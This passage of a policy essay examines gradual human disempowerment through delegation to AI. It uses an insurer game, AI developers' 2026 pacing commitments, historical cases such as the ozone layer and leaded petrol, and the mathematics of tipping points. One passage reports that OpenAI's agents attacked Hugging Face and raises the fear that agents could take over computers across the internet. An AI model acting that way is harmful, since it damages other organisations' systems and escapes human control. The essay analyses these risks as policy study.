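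The closed loop is the most speculative step, since companies today ultimately sell mostly to people. But a company could face the pressure long before any loop closed. If repair firms' software is designed around insurers approving quotes within seconds, an insurer that takes two days will find fewer firms willing to work with it.

Critch and Russell also give an example of people controlling a harm they could not notice. Small amounts of lead in food can slowly damage mental health, but people can't notice the lead in a single meal. Regulators tested food and required records, which was possible because scientists had already worked out what to measure. It is much harder to work out what to measure for human influence.

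### Why agreement gets harder

The companies that profit from delegation will usually organise more easily than the people who lose from it. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that members of a large group seldom work for a shared benefit unless someone compels or rewards them individually, because each can leave the work to others. Ten insurers could share the bill for a lobbyist, while a million policyholders who each lost a little would probably not bother. Critch and Russell point out that people built the oil industry but now struggle to regulate it, partly because oil companies interfere. Automated industries would likewise have more money to spend on lobbying as they grew.

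An agreement also becomes harder to reach as more parties have to join. If each party independently has a 90% chance of accepting, the chance that all of them accept is about 73% with three parties and about 35% with ten.

Organisations also come to depend on the income. Quartz reported that in January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap". In November, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Its managers now have many more investors to answer to if they slow down.

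### What makes agreement easier

The ten insurers would behave differently if they expected to face the same choice every year. Suppose they all hold back and agree that if one delegates, the rest will follow the next year. An insurer that breaks the agreement gains 2.5 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year, so by the third year it has lost more than it gained. If its rivals need two years to notice, it stays ahead until the fifth year. Quick detection therefore makes the agreement much stronger. But the threat does little to deter an insurer that expects its early lead to drive the others out of business.

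A government could also make companies pay for the harm they cause. Each delegation costs the other nine insurers 4.5 in total. If an insurer had to pay that amount to delegate, it would hold back while four or fewer rivals had delegated. Once six had, holding back would cost it 4.9, so it would pay the charge and delegate. A charge large enough to prevent widespread delegation early on would therefore be too small to reverse it later.

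Part of the gain from delegation comes from government policy. *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that employers must pay social contributions and follow rules on wages and safety when they employ people, but face few equivalent costs when they use AI systems. A government could narrow this gap without deciding whether any particular system is dangerous.

Evidence of harm usually gets clearer with time, and people may also learn to use a delay better. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. It compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair objection to acting as early as possible, but it applies better to research on AI models than to keeping human skills, which an office can lose while it waits.

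### What AI developers did in 2026

Like the insurers, frontier AI companies are under pressure not to stop unless their rivals do, though they compete to build models rather than to use them. There are far fewer of these companies, which should make it easier for them to agree, so their behaviour in 2026 is a test of whether competitors can hold back under fairly favourable conditions.

In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The game would predict this, since a promise to stop alone is hardest to keep when rivals are close.

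In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies.

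John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he had signed the public letter to help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. A company that would slow down if its rivals did needs to know that they would do the same, and they need to know this about the company. A public letter helps with that, but it does not bind anyone. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood in August to a caution flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. But he noted that AI companies, unlike racing drivers, had no formal agreement.

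In September, Amodei proposed three steps. First, a company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to its work. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments because some of these agreements could be illegal. Finally, democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, but it did not commit to slowing down alone.

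Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and supported access for evaluators, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. OpenAI then made the same commitment, a small example of one company's restraint leading a rival to match it. But Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have given evaluators less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets. If evaluators cannot see enough to tell whether a company is keeping its promises, rivals will be slower to detect a breach.

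### Restraint without an agreement

OpenAI also held back on its own, pausing in September and shelving GPT-6.1 Astra without making either step depend on rivals doing the same. The company later said that the pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It also put off selling shares to the public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, Huamani and Chan (2026) reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

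Anthropic announced on November 30 that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. According to UA.News, Anthropic kept doing smaller-scale research, which will make up for some of the lost time.

These decisions are evidence against the simplest version of the game, in which nobody ever holds back alone. A delay of a few weeks may harm a developer less than it would in the game, and a developer whose models attack other companies has its own reasons to stop. Amodei offers another explanation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that good safety practices attract employees and customers, so rivals copy them in a "race to the top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much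 more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may exaggerate how much the practice mattered to seem a good fit.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026). But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and some investors may have hoped that new laws would burden Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic.

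Anthropic did much less alone than it asked the law to require of everyone. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, but Anthropic adopted a waiting period of 14 days, which Parekh notes is far shorter. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presented his company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. He also said that self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public.

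OpenAI published a proposal on the same day. It wants shared standards so that companies do not put themselves "at a competitive disadvantage" by being careful, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. Its proposed limits would bind the whole industry, but it decided to publish some commercially sensitive figures unilaterally. These show its models' progress in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI thinks they could help set common thresholds.

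### What governments did

On September 29, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an oversight team, outside evaluation and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It names no common auditor or testing method, though the companies are to meet regularly to work out standards (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). A company that follows the accord could therefore learn little about whether its rivals are following it.

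The United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Its aims included sharing methods for testing advanced models and setting up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Neither government agreed to slow down. In September, China had called the proposals to pace AI a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

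American restraint may depend less on China's consent than the game suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from them. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that already work, so if American developers slow down, Chinese developers have less to learn from. On this view, the United States could probably regulate its developers and keep some of its lead, although the estimates are uncertain. A leading insurer in the insurers' game has less protection, because its rivals can buy AI systems without copying anything from it.

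### Which danger the proposals address

Nearly all of these efforts concern acute danger. In September, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI was starting to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet. The White House accord focuses on cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.

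When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). This agreement resembles a law requiring human officers to command the armed forces. But Bessent's account does not cover how either country would check that the other was complying.

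OpenAI comes closest to describing gradual disempowerment in *People must remain in control of the future*, written with Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. *People must remain in control of the future* says that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and that people must preserve their agency. It proposes limits on how far AI's capabilities exceed people's. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further by permanently banning "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

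Such limits restrict how capable AI can be, but gradual disempowerment also depends on how much people delegate to it. Amodei's proposed waiting period would restrict delegation, but only in AI development, where it would keep people involved in building each new model. The insurers could hand every claim to a system well below any proposed limit. To prevent that, a government would need a rule about who decides claims, and it would have to apply it to all ten insurers at once.

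## Shared harms that societies foresaw: failures and successes

In 1987, governments agreed to limit the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, with one rule for all competitors, and every country eventually joined. Governments have done much worse at limiting greenhouse gases, although scientists warned an American president about them in 1965. People foresaw both harms, so cases like these show how societies respond to early warnings about slow damage.

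### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's villages

In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the biologist Garrett Hardin described herders who share a pasture and face the same problem as the ten insurers. A herder who adds a cow keeps all the profit but bears only part of the lost grazing, so each herder keeps adding cows until they ruin the pasture, even though they can see it happening. Hardin thought appeals to conscience would fail because people who ignore them benefit. He wanted either private ownership or "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes and enforceable limits.

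The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that many real villages had solved the problem themselves. In Törbel, in the Swiss Alps, a rule from 1517 let each household send only as many cows to the summer pasture as it could feed through the winter. The official who enforced the rule kept half the fines, so he had a reason to count carefully.

Ostrom compared commons that had lasted for centuries with others that had failed, and found eight conditions that the lasting ones tended to meet. People know where the resource ends and who may use it. The rules suit local conditions, and most people who must follow the rules can help change them. The monitors are users or answer to the users. Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences. People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply, and the government respects their right to organise. Large commons also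 need small groups nested within bigger ones.

Laboratory experiments support her view that Hardin's herders fail partly because they never talk. In a 1992 study, Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner had groups share a simulated resource. Groups that could not communicate earned roughly a fifth of the possible profit. Groups that could talk between rounds earned about three quarters, and groups that also chose their own system of fines earned about nine tenths.

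However, Ostrom's successful commons had only 50 to 15,000 users, lay within one country, and belonged to people who depended on them. Ten insurers could meet several of her conditions, since each knows who the others are and could audit them. But if delegating claims to AI mainly harms claimants and workers, the insurers could manage their agreement well and still leave out the people who most need a say in it.

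### Newfoundland cod

Larger cases are easier to compare if we ask the same questions about each: when a credible warning came, when scientists measured the harm, when governments set binding limits, what people lost in the meantime, and what recovered.

Boats off Newfoundland and Labrador caught a record 810,000 tonnes of northern cod in 1968, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026). Catches then fell through the 1970s. Canada took control of the waters out to 200 miles in 1977, and the fishery briefly recovered.

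Government scientists estimated the cod stock partly from how much fish trawlers caught per hour. Trawler crews kept getting better at finding the remaining shoals, so their catches stayed high while the cod declined. Inshore fishers, who set traps and nets near the coast, did see their catches fall. In 1986, their association commissioned biologists, who argued that the official estimates were too high. By 1989, the government's own scientists agreed and advised a quota of 125,000 tonnes. The fisheries minister set it at 235,000, mainly to protect jobs. Three years later, so few cod remained that the government closed the fishery, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs.

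The government announced a two-year closure, but it did not reopen the commercial fishery until 2024. It has since raised the quota from 18,000 tonnes to 59,000, according to SeafoodSource's *Canada increases Northern cod quota by 55 percent*. That is still only 7% of the 1968 catch, although that catch was far more than the stock could sustain. Oceans North (2026), a conservation group, worries that the quota is rising too fast. Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates that if people take about 64,000 tonnes a year, there is a 44% chance that the stock will be smaller in 2029 than it is now, compared with 21% if they take none.

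The department now thinks it 70% likely that the stock is in its "healthy zone". It defines that zone by the stock size that would support the largest lasting catch, and it has revised that size downward. It acknowledges that the stock's status has therefore improved more than the amount of fish would justify. Each revision may have good scientific reasons, but the effect resembles a shifting baseline. Recovery is also not guaranteed, since another Canadian cod stock is at 24% of the level below which the department places it in the critical zone (Fisheries and Oceans Canada, 2026).

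### Climate change

In 1965, President Johnson's science advisers warned him that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels might measurably change the climate by 2000. They suggested spreading reflective particles over the oceans and did not discuss burning less fuel. By 1995, an international panel of scientists had concluded that the evidence pointed to a discernible human influence on the climate. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions limits, but only for richer countries, and the United States never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses the size of its own pledge.

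Each year, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) compares these pledges with what is necessary. Its 2026 report puts emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, almost the same as in 2024. Current policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, and the pledges to 2.6°C, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). The world has already warmed by about 1.4°C, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*.

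Delay has changed what counts as success. UNEP now says that the world can no longer avoid passing 1.5°C of warming by a significant margin, and describes a way to return to that level by 2100. That would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, equal to eight years of current emissions, and UNEP isn't sure that anyone can do it on that scale. Each year at today's rate adds another 40 billion tonnes. In terms of the deadline *T*, people can still stop making things worse, but it may already be too late to undo the damage.

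The failure is only partial, because policy and technology have made some progress. Dawn reports that the world was heading for about 4°C of warming when governments signed the Paris Agreement. Since then, renewable electricity capacity has grown three times faster than experts expected, and solar power seven times faster, according to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026). UNEP reviewed more than 220 climate policies and found that many had cut emissions.

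A country can seem to make progress on climate by abandoning its pledge. The gap between what countries have pledged and what their policies would deliver appeared to narrow in the 2026 report, but according to the Mail & Guardian, this was largely because the United States left the Paris Agreement and UNEP stopped counting its pledge. A housing ministry could likewise seem to make progress by dropping its target for how many claims people should decide.

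### Antibiotic resistance

Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his Nobel lecture of December 1945 that bacteria could become resistant to it. He imagined a man who takes too little penicillin for a sore throat and infects his wife with bacteria that the drug no longer kills. At one London hospital, the share of staphylococcus infections that resisted penicillin rose from 14% in 1946 to 59% in 1948.

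No treaty limits the use of antibiotics. In 1986, Sweden banned their use to make farm animals grow faster, and the European Union completed a similar ban in 2006, 61 years after Fleming's warning. According to estimates published in *The Lancet* in 2024, resistant bacteria directly caused about 1.14 million deaths in 2021 and contributed to 4.71 million. The same researchers forecast 39 million deaths directly caused by resistance between 2025 and 2050 if trends continue.

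New antibiotics hid the problem of resistance for decades, because doctors could switch to another drug when one stopped working. Each switch was sensible but made the loss of the earlier drug seem acceptable. Still, some local corrections have worked. England made hospitals report bloodstream infections with MRSA, a resistant staphylococcus, and in 2004 set a target of halving them. By 2012 these infections had fallen by more than 80%, largely through better hygiene and infection control.

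### The ozone layer

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured the damage. In 1985, British scientists reported that ozone over their Antarctic station was thinning sharply each spring. Two years later, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol.

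At first, the treaty only required countries to halve their production of the main CFCs by the end of the century, with more time for poorer countries. Scientists reviewed the evidence regularly, and governments tightened the limits until they had agreed to stop production almost completely. This is incrementalism working well, because each step produced information and made the next easier. Countries that joined also restricted trade in CFCs with those that stayed out, which made staying out less attractive. The Ozone Secretariat, which serves the treaty, says countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. In November 2026, they agreed on $695 million to help poorer countries comply over the next three years.

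The ozone hole kept deepening after the treaty because CFCs stay in the air for decades. The lowest yearly reading fell from 194 Dobson units (a measure of the ozone overhead) in 1979 to 124 in 1985 and 73 in 1994, according to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026). The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

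Judging this recovery by a single year could easily be misleading. WMO (2026) found that the 2025 ozone hole was among the least severe in more than two decades. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years because of unusual winds, but NOAA (2026) reports that it would have been even larger if chemical levels had been as high as in 2000.

The treaty also has gaps. It exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use to make other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that these emissions are slowing the recovery. The emissions and space debris together could delay the recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

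Monitoring has caught violations. In 2018, researchers found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions soon fell sharply. But Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that the monitoring network is shrinking, and the treaty's members failed in November to agree on how to run new stations. Successfully correcting a harm can thus weaken the monitoring needed to check that the correction lasts.

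### Leaded petrol

In 1921, Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that adding a lead compound to gasoline stopped engines from knocking. A scientist at the US Public Health Service warned in 1922, before the compound went on sale, that it was dangerous. In 1924, five workers died at a refinery that was making it. The physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted in 1925 that lead would poison the public so gradually that most cars would depend on leaded gasoline before the government noticed.

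He was right. The industry funded most of the research for four decades, and its leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, argued that the lead in people's bodies was natural and harmless. In 1965, the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that people carried about a hundred times more lead than their distant ancestors had. The United States began to limit lead in petrol in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

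The benefits came quickly once countries acted. Average blood lead in the United States fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990. But people who had suffered brain damage from lead as children did not recover. A 2022 study by Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated that leaded petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or almost three per person.

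### How long the responses took

| Case | Credible warning | Harm measured | Binding action | Lost meanwhile | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern cod | 1986 | 1989 | 1992 | Most of the stock, about 30,000 jobs | Stock partly, after 32 years |
| Climate change | 1965 | By 1995 | 1997, for richer countries only | About 1.4°C of warming so far | Slower projected warming |
| Antibiotic resistance | 1945 | 1946–48 | No global limit | 1.14 million deaths in 2021 alone | Some local gains |
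| Ozone layer | 1974 | 1985 | 1987 | Decades of thinner ozone | On course for the 2040s to 2060s |
| Leaded petrol | 1922 | 1965 | 1970s in the US, 2021 worldwide | Children's health and intelligence | Blood lead, but not the lost intelligence |

Canada took only six years to act on the warning about cod, less than half the time governments took to protect the ozone layer. It still failed to save the stock, because trawlers could destroy it in less time.

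People also had very different kinds of evidence when they acted. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had fully established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. With antibiotics, doctors measured the harm almost immediately, but this did not lead to a global limit. Noticing and measuring a harm is therefore not enough, as Kulveit and colleagues argued about AI.

The European Environment Agency examined many more cases in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, with 14 studies in 2001 and 20 more in 2013. It found that officials often mistook a lack of evidence of harm for evidence of no harm. They also tended to ignore workers, local people and others who were not recognised experts, as Canadian scientists did with inshore fishers. The agency recommended long-term monitoring, research into blind spots, and keeping regulators independent of the industries they oversee.

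A sceptic would reply that these warnings all proved right, and that acting on every alarm would waste a great deal. In the 2013 volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner looked for false alarms by examining 88 cases in which critics had said that governments regulated something harmless. They judged only four to be real false alarms. One was the American swine flu campaign of 1976, in which more than 40 million people were vaccinated against an epidemic that never came, and some developed a rare nerve disease.

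This is evidence that critics exaggerate how often governments overreact. But the rate of 4 in 88 doesn't apply to warnings in general, because the study started with warnings that had led to regulation or a serious dispute. Officials dismiss many weak warnings before they get that far. Several of the 88 cases also remained scientifically uncertain.

### What separated success from failure

A good substitute helps, but people may not have one when they first need it. In 1987, some uses of CFCs still had no replacement, and the treaty gave companies a reason to develop one. Ethanol could already stop engine knock in the 1920s, but oil companies preferred lead, which was cheap and which they could control through patents. Many Newfoundland villages had no comparable source of work to replace fishing.

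A rule is easier to enforce when there are few producers. Governments could limit CFCs at the factories without inspecting every refrigerator, while a limit on antibiotics has to reach millions of doctors, farmers and patients. But a handful of companies can also organise well in their own defence, as the lead industry did for decades.

Harm is easier to act on when people can trace it to one cause. Nearly all CFCs come from industry, and researchers can detect them in the air. Antibiotic resistance is harder to trace, because a laboratory can show that an infection is resistant but can seldom show whose prescription caused the resistance.

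It also matters who pays to stop the harm. A few large chemical companies could pay much of the cost of replacing CFCs, and a fund helped poorer countries. The cost of the cod quota fell on one region with few other jobs, so ministers were reluctant to impose it. Cutting emissions affects almost everyone who heats a home or drives.

Industry's position may matter most. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, opposed regulation for years. It backed international limits in 1986, when it expected to be able to sell the replacements. American carmakers, important backers of leaded petrol, dropped their support when they adopted catalytic converters to meet rules on other pollutants, because lead ruins the converters. By contrast, Exxon's own scientists forecast global warming accurately from the late 1970s, according to a 2023 study by Geoffrey Supran and colleagues, while the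 company publicly stressed doubt.

### Scoring delegation to AI

The table scores each feature from 0 (makes correction harder) to 2 (makes correction easier). The scores are judgements, and another person might reasonably change several of them by a point.

| Case and date | Substitute | Few producers | Traceable harm | Cost falls on a few who can bear it | Industry support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
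| Ozone, 1987 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Leaded petrol, 1975 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Leaded petrol, 1925 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Northern cod, 1989 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Climate change, 2026 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Antibiotics, 2026 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Delegation to AI, 2026 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Leaded petrol is the most informative comparison because so little about the product changed. In both 1925 and 1975, it had few producers and a known substitute. In between, scientists traced the harm and carmakers gained a reason to want lead removed. This suggests that having few producers and a known substitute helps little while the harm is disputed and the industry is united. One case cannot prove this, especially since environmental law and public attitudes also changed.

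Delegation to AI scores 1 for having a substitute because people can still do most of the work themselves. A housing office in 2026 has a better substitute for AI than a refrigerator company had for CFCs in 1974. But CFC replacements improved with time and investment, whereas caseworkers' skills will probably decline if they go unused, so the score could fall to 0 within a few years.

It also gets 1 for producers. A few companies develop the most capable models, and governments could regulate them much as they regulated CFC factories. However, millions of offices and firms decide whether to delegate, and some of them run models they have downloaded. A developer cannot easily tell whether an office uses a model to suggest decisions or to make them.

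Traceability scores 0. Nobody can measure lost influence the way they can measure lead in air or blood, and if refusals rise, an office can blame a change in the rules or the economy. Planting errors and recording who decided each claim would raise this score and cost far less than the measurements that established the harm from lead. Until many offices keep such records, a national loss of human judgement will be hard to demonstrate.

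The cost of stopping also scores 0, because it would fall on almost everyone who saves money by delegating to AI. Each housing office would have to pay for more caseworkers, and each insurer that stopped on its own would lose business to competitors that didn't. A government could cover some of these costs with a tax on AI companies, much as richer countries pay into the ozone fund, but no such arrangement exists on a large scale.

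Industry support gets 1, which is generous. The binding rules that leading AI companies asked for in 2026 would mostly not restrict delegation, and the companies earn more when customers delegate more. DuPont could support limits on CFCs because it hoped to sell the replacement. If a rule required human caseworkers, AI companies would have little prospect of profiting from supplying them, though professional bodies and training colleges might gain.

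AI's total of 3 is close to the failures' totals and well below ozone's. The total shouldn't be read as a probability, because the features come from explanations of these same cases, so they were bound to fit fairly well, and the table weights all five equally without evidence that they matter equally. The individual scores are more useful because they show what people could change.

### The cases that nobody remembers

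Famous cases are also a biased sample. Harms that people correct early do little damage and attract less writing than disasters, so a list like this one contains too many failures. In the late 1990s, programmers repaired many computer systems that stored years as two digits and might have failed on January 1, 2000. Little went wrong that day, and many people now remember the problem as a false alarm. Successful repairs would have had much the same result, though the false alarm view may be partly right, since some countries that spent much less on repairs also had few failures.

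A better estimate would start with warnings instead of outcomes. Researchers could list every credible warning that scientists gave in, say, 1970, and check whether each harm appeared and whether anyone stopped it. This would include quiet successes and false alarms. It would still miss slow harms that nobody had noticed yet, such as those from CFCs, which companies had been selling for four decades by 1970.

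## Thresholds inside gradual change

Steady pressure can push a system past a threshold, after which it changes abruptly and stays changed even when the pressure eases. Northern cod stayed scarce for decades after Canada closed the fishery and most of the fishing stopped. If human influence declines in this way, people could find every step tolerable and then be unable to go back.

A critical transition is an abrupt shift to a different state after a small further change in conditions. Ecologists have studied these shifts most closely in shallow lakes.

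### Why a murky lake stays murky

A shallow lake in its natural state is usually clear, with plants growing on the bottom. According to *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001), the water often stays clear for a long time as phosphorus and other nutrients build up. Then the nutrients pass a critical level, algae cloud the water, and most of the plants disappear.

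Before the collapse, the plants help keep the water clear. They take up nutrients, hold the mud in place and give algae-eating water fleas shelter from fish. Clear water lets light reach the plants. Once the plants are gone, fish eat the water fleas and stir up the mud as they feed, so the water stays murky.

Cutting nutrients to their level just before the collapse is therefore often not enough. This is called hysteresis, and it means people have to push conditions back past the point of collapse to recover the old state. Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands lost its underwater plants around 1970 and regained them only in the 1990s, when phosphorus was below the level at which they had vanished. Managers can sometimes speed recovery by removing most of the fish for a while, but only if nutrient levels are not too high.

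A housing office could have a similar feedback. As caseworkers decide fewer claims, they lose skill, which gives managers a reason to send them fewer still. To recover, the office might need to suspend its AI system for a few months so caseworkers could practise, much as lake managers remove fish. Nobody has measured this feedback in an office, though. Even some lakes lack one, and deep lakes may respond smoothly to nutrients.

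### The mathematics of a fold

A single equation reproduces this behaviour:

dx/dt = *a* + *x* − *x*³

Here *x* is the state of the system, *a* is the pressure on it, and dx/dt is how fast *x* changes. A low *x* represents a clear lake and a high *x* a murky one. When *a* is 0, the system can rest at *x* = −1, 0 or 1. The points at −1 and 1 are stable because the system returns to them after a small push, while 0 is unstable because even the slightest push sends the system away from it.

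Suppose the system starts at −1 and *a* rises slowly. The lower resting point moves up and the middle one moves down until they merge, when *a* reaches 0.385 and *x* is −0.58. Beyond that, only the upper resting point exists, so *x* jumps to 1.15. If *a* then goes back to 0, *x* settles at 1, not at −1, where it started. It returns to the lower state only when *a* falls below −0.385. Mathematicians call each of these turning points a fold, because a graph of the resting points bends back on itself there.

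Well before the jump, the system becomes easier to push into the upper state. Moving *x* past the middle point takes a push of 1 when *a* is 0, but only 0.11 when *a* is 0.38. Scheffer and colleagues define resilience as the size of the push a system can withstand without changing state, and they warn that people tend to blame the final push instead of the earlier loss of resilience. Lake Apopka in Florida deteriorated after a hurricane wiped out its plants in 1947, but changes in the surrounding farmland had already made it vulnerable.

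### When the speed of change matters

A system can also tip because conditions change too fast, even if it could have adapted to the same change had it come more slowly. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes this rate-induced tipping from tipping at a fold and tipping caused by a chance shock.

In the simplest version of their model, the resting point moves at a steady speed and the system follows some distance behind:

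lag = speed of change ÷ speed of recovery

The system tips if it lags behind changing conditions by more than a fixed limit. Suppose an institution recovers at a rate of 0.5 a year and can survive a lag of up to 4 units. If conditions move by 1 unit a year, the lag settles at 2 units and the institution copes. If they move by 3 units a year, the lag grows towards 6 units and the institution tips when it passes 4, even if the total change in conditions is the same in both cases.

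This supports the case for delegating more slowly, which could prevent a collapse altogether. But at a fold, slower change only postpones the collapse unless people use the time to stop or to strengthen the system.

### Warning signs and how often they fail

Near a fold, the forces that return a system to its resting point weaken, so each small shock takes longer to fade. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, explain how this critical slowing down might reveal a threshold before the system crosses it. More of each shock remains when the next one arrives, so the system's state resembles its previous state more closely, which statisticians measure as autocorrelation. The leftover shocks also add up, so the state varies more widely.

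If a fraction α of each disturbance survives until the next, and the shocks themselves have a variance of σ², then

variance of the state = σ² / (1 − α²).

As α approaches 1, the variance grows without limit. The table applies this to the fold model, with one shock per unit of time and σ² = 1.

| Pressure *a* | Push that tips the system | Time to halve a small shock | Autocorrelation (α) | Variance |
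|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 1.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 1.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 1.22 |
| 0.38 | 0.11 | 3.7 | 0.83 | 3.2 |

When *a* is 0.3, it is almost 80% of the way to the threshold. Recovery already takes more than twice as long as at the start, but the variance has risen by only about a fifth. Testing recovery directly therefore gives a clearer warning than watching for larger swings. Scheffer and colleagues add that the test shocks can be small enough not to risk tipping the system.

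The signals have worked in at least one large experiment. Over three years, researchers gradually added predatory fish to a lake to upset its food web and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) reports that the signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

They are much less reliable without such a comparison. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, used three sets of data: a simulated population, water fleas in a laboratory and an ice-core record of a past glaciation. They fitted two models to each set, one of a stable system and one of a system approaching a fold, and ran each model 500 times. When they allowed false alarms in 5% of the stable runs, rising variance caught 25% of the approaching collapses for the simulated population, but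 5.0% for the water fleas and 5.4% for the ice core, which is no better than chance.

A more sensitive alarm would have detected 90% of the collapses, but would also have gone off in 49%, 81% and 93% of the stable runs. Boettiger and Hastings did better by comparing how well the two models fitted the data, which detected 61%, 34% and 100% of the collapses at the same 5% rate of false alarms. But they describe even these tests as a best case, because they assumed that any collapse would come from a fold.

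False alarms matter more when real thresholds are rare. If 100 of 2,000 institutions were approaching a threshold, an alarm that caught 25% of them and went off falsely for 5% of the rest would produce 25 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only about one alarm in five would be correct.

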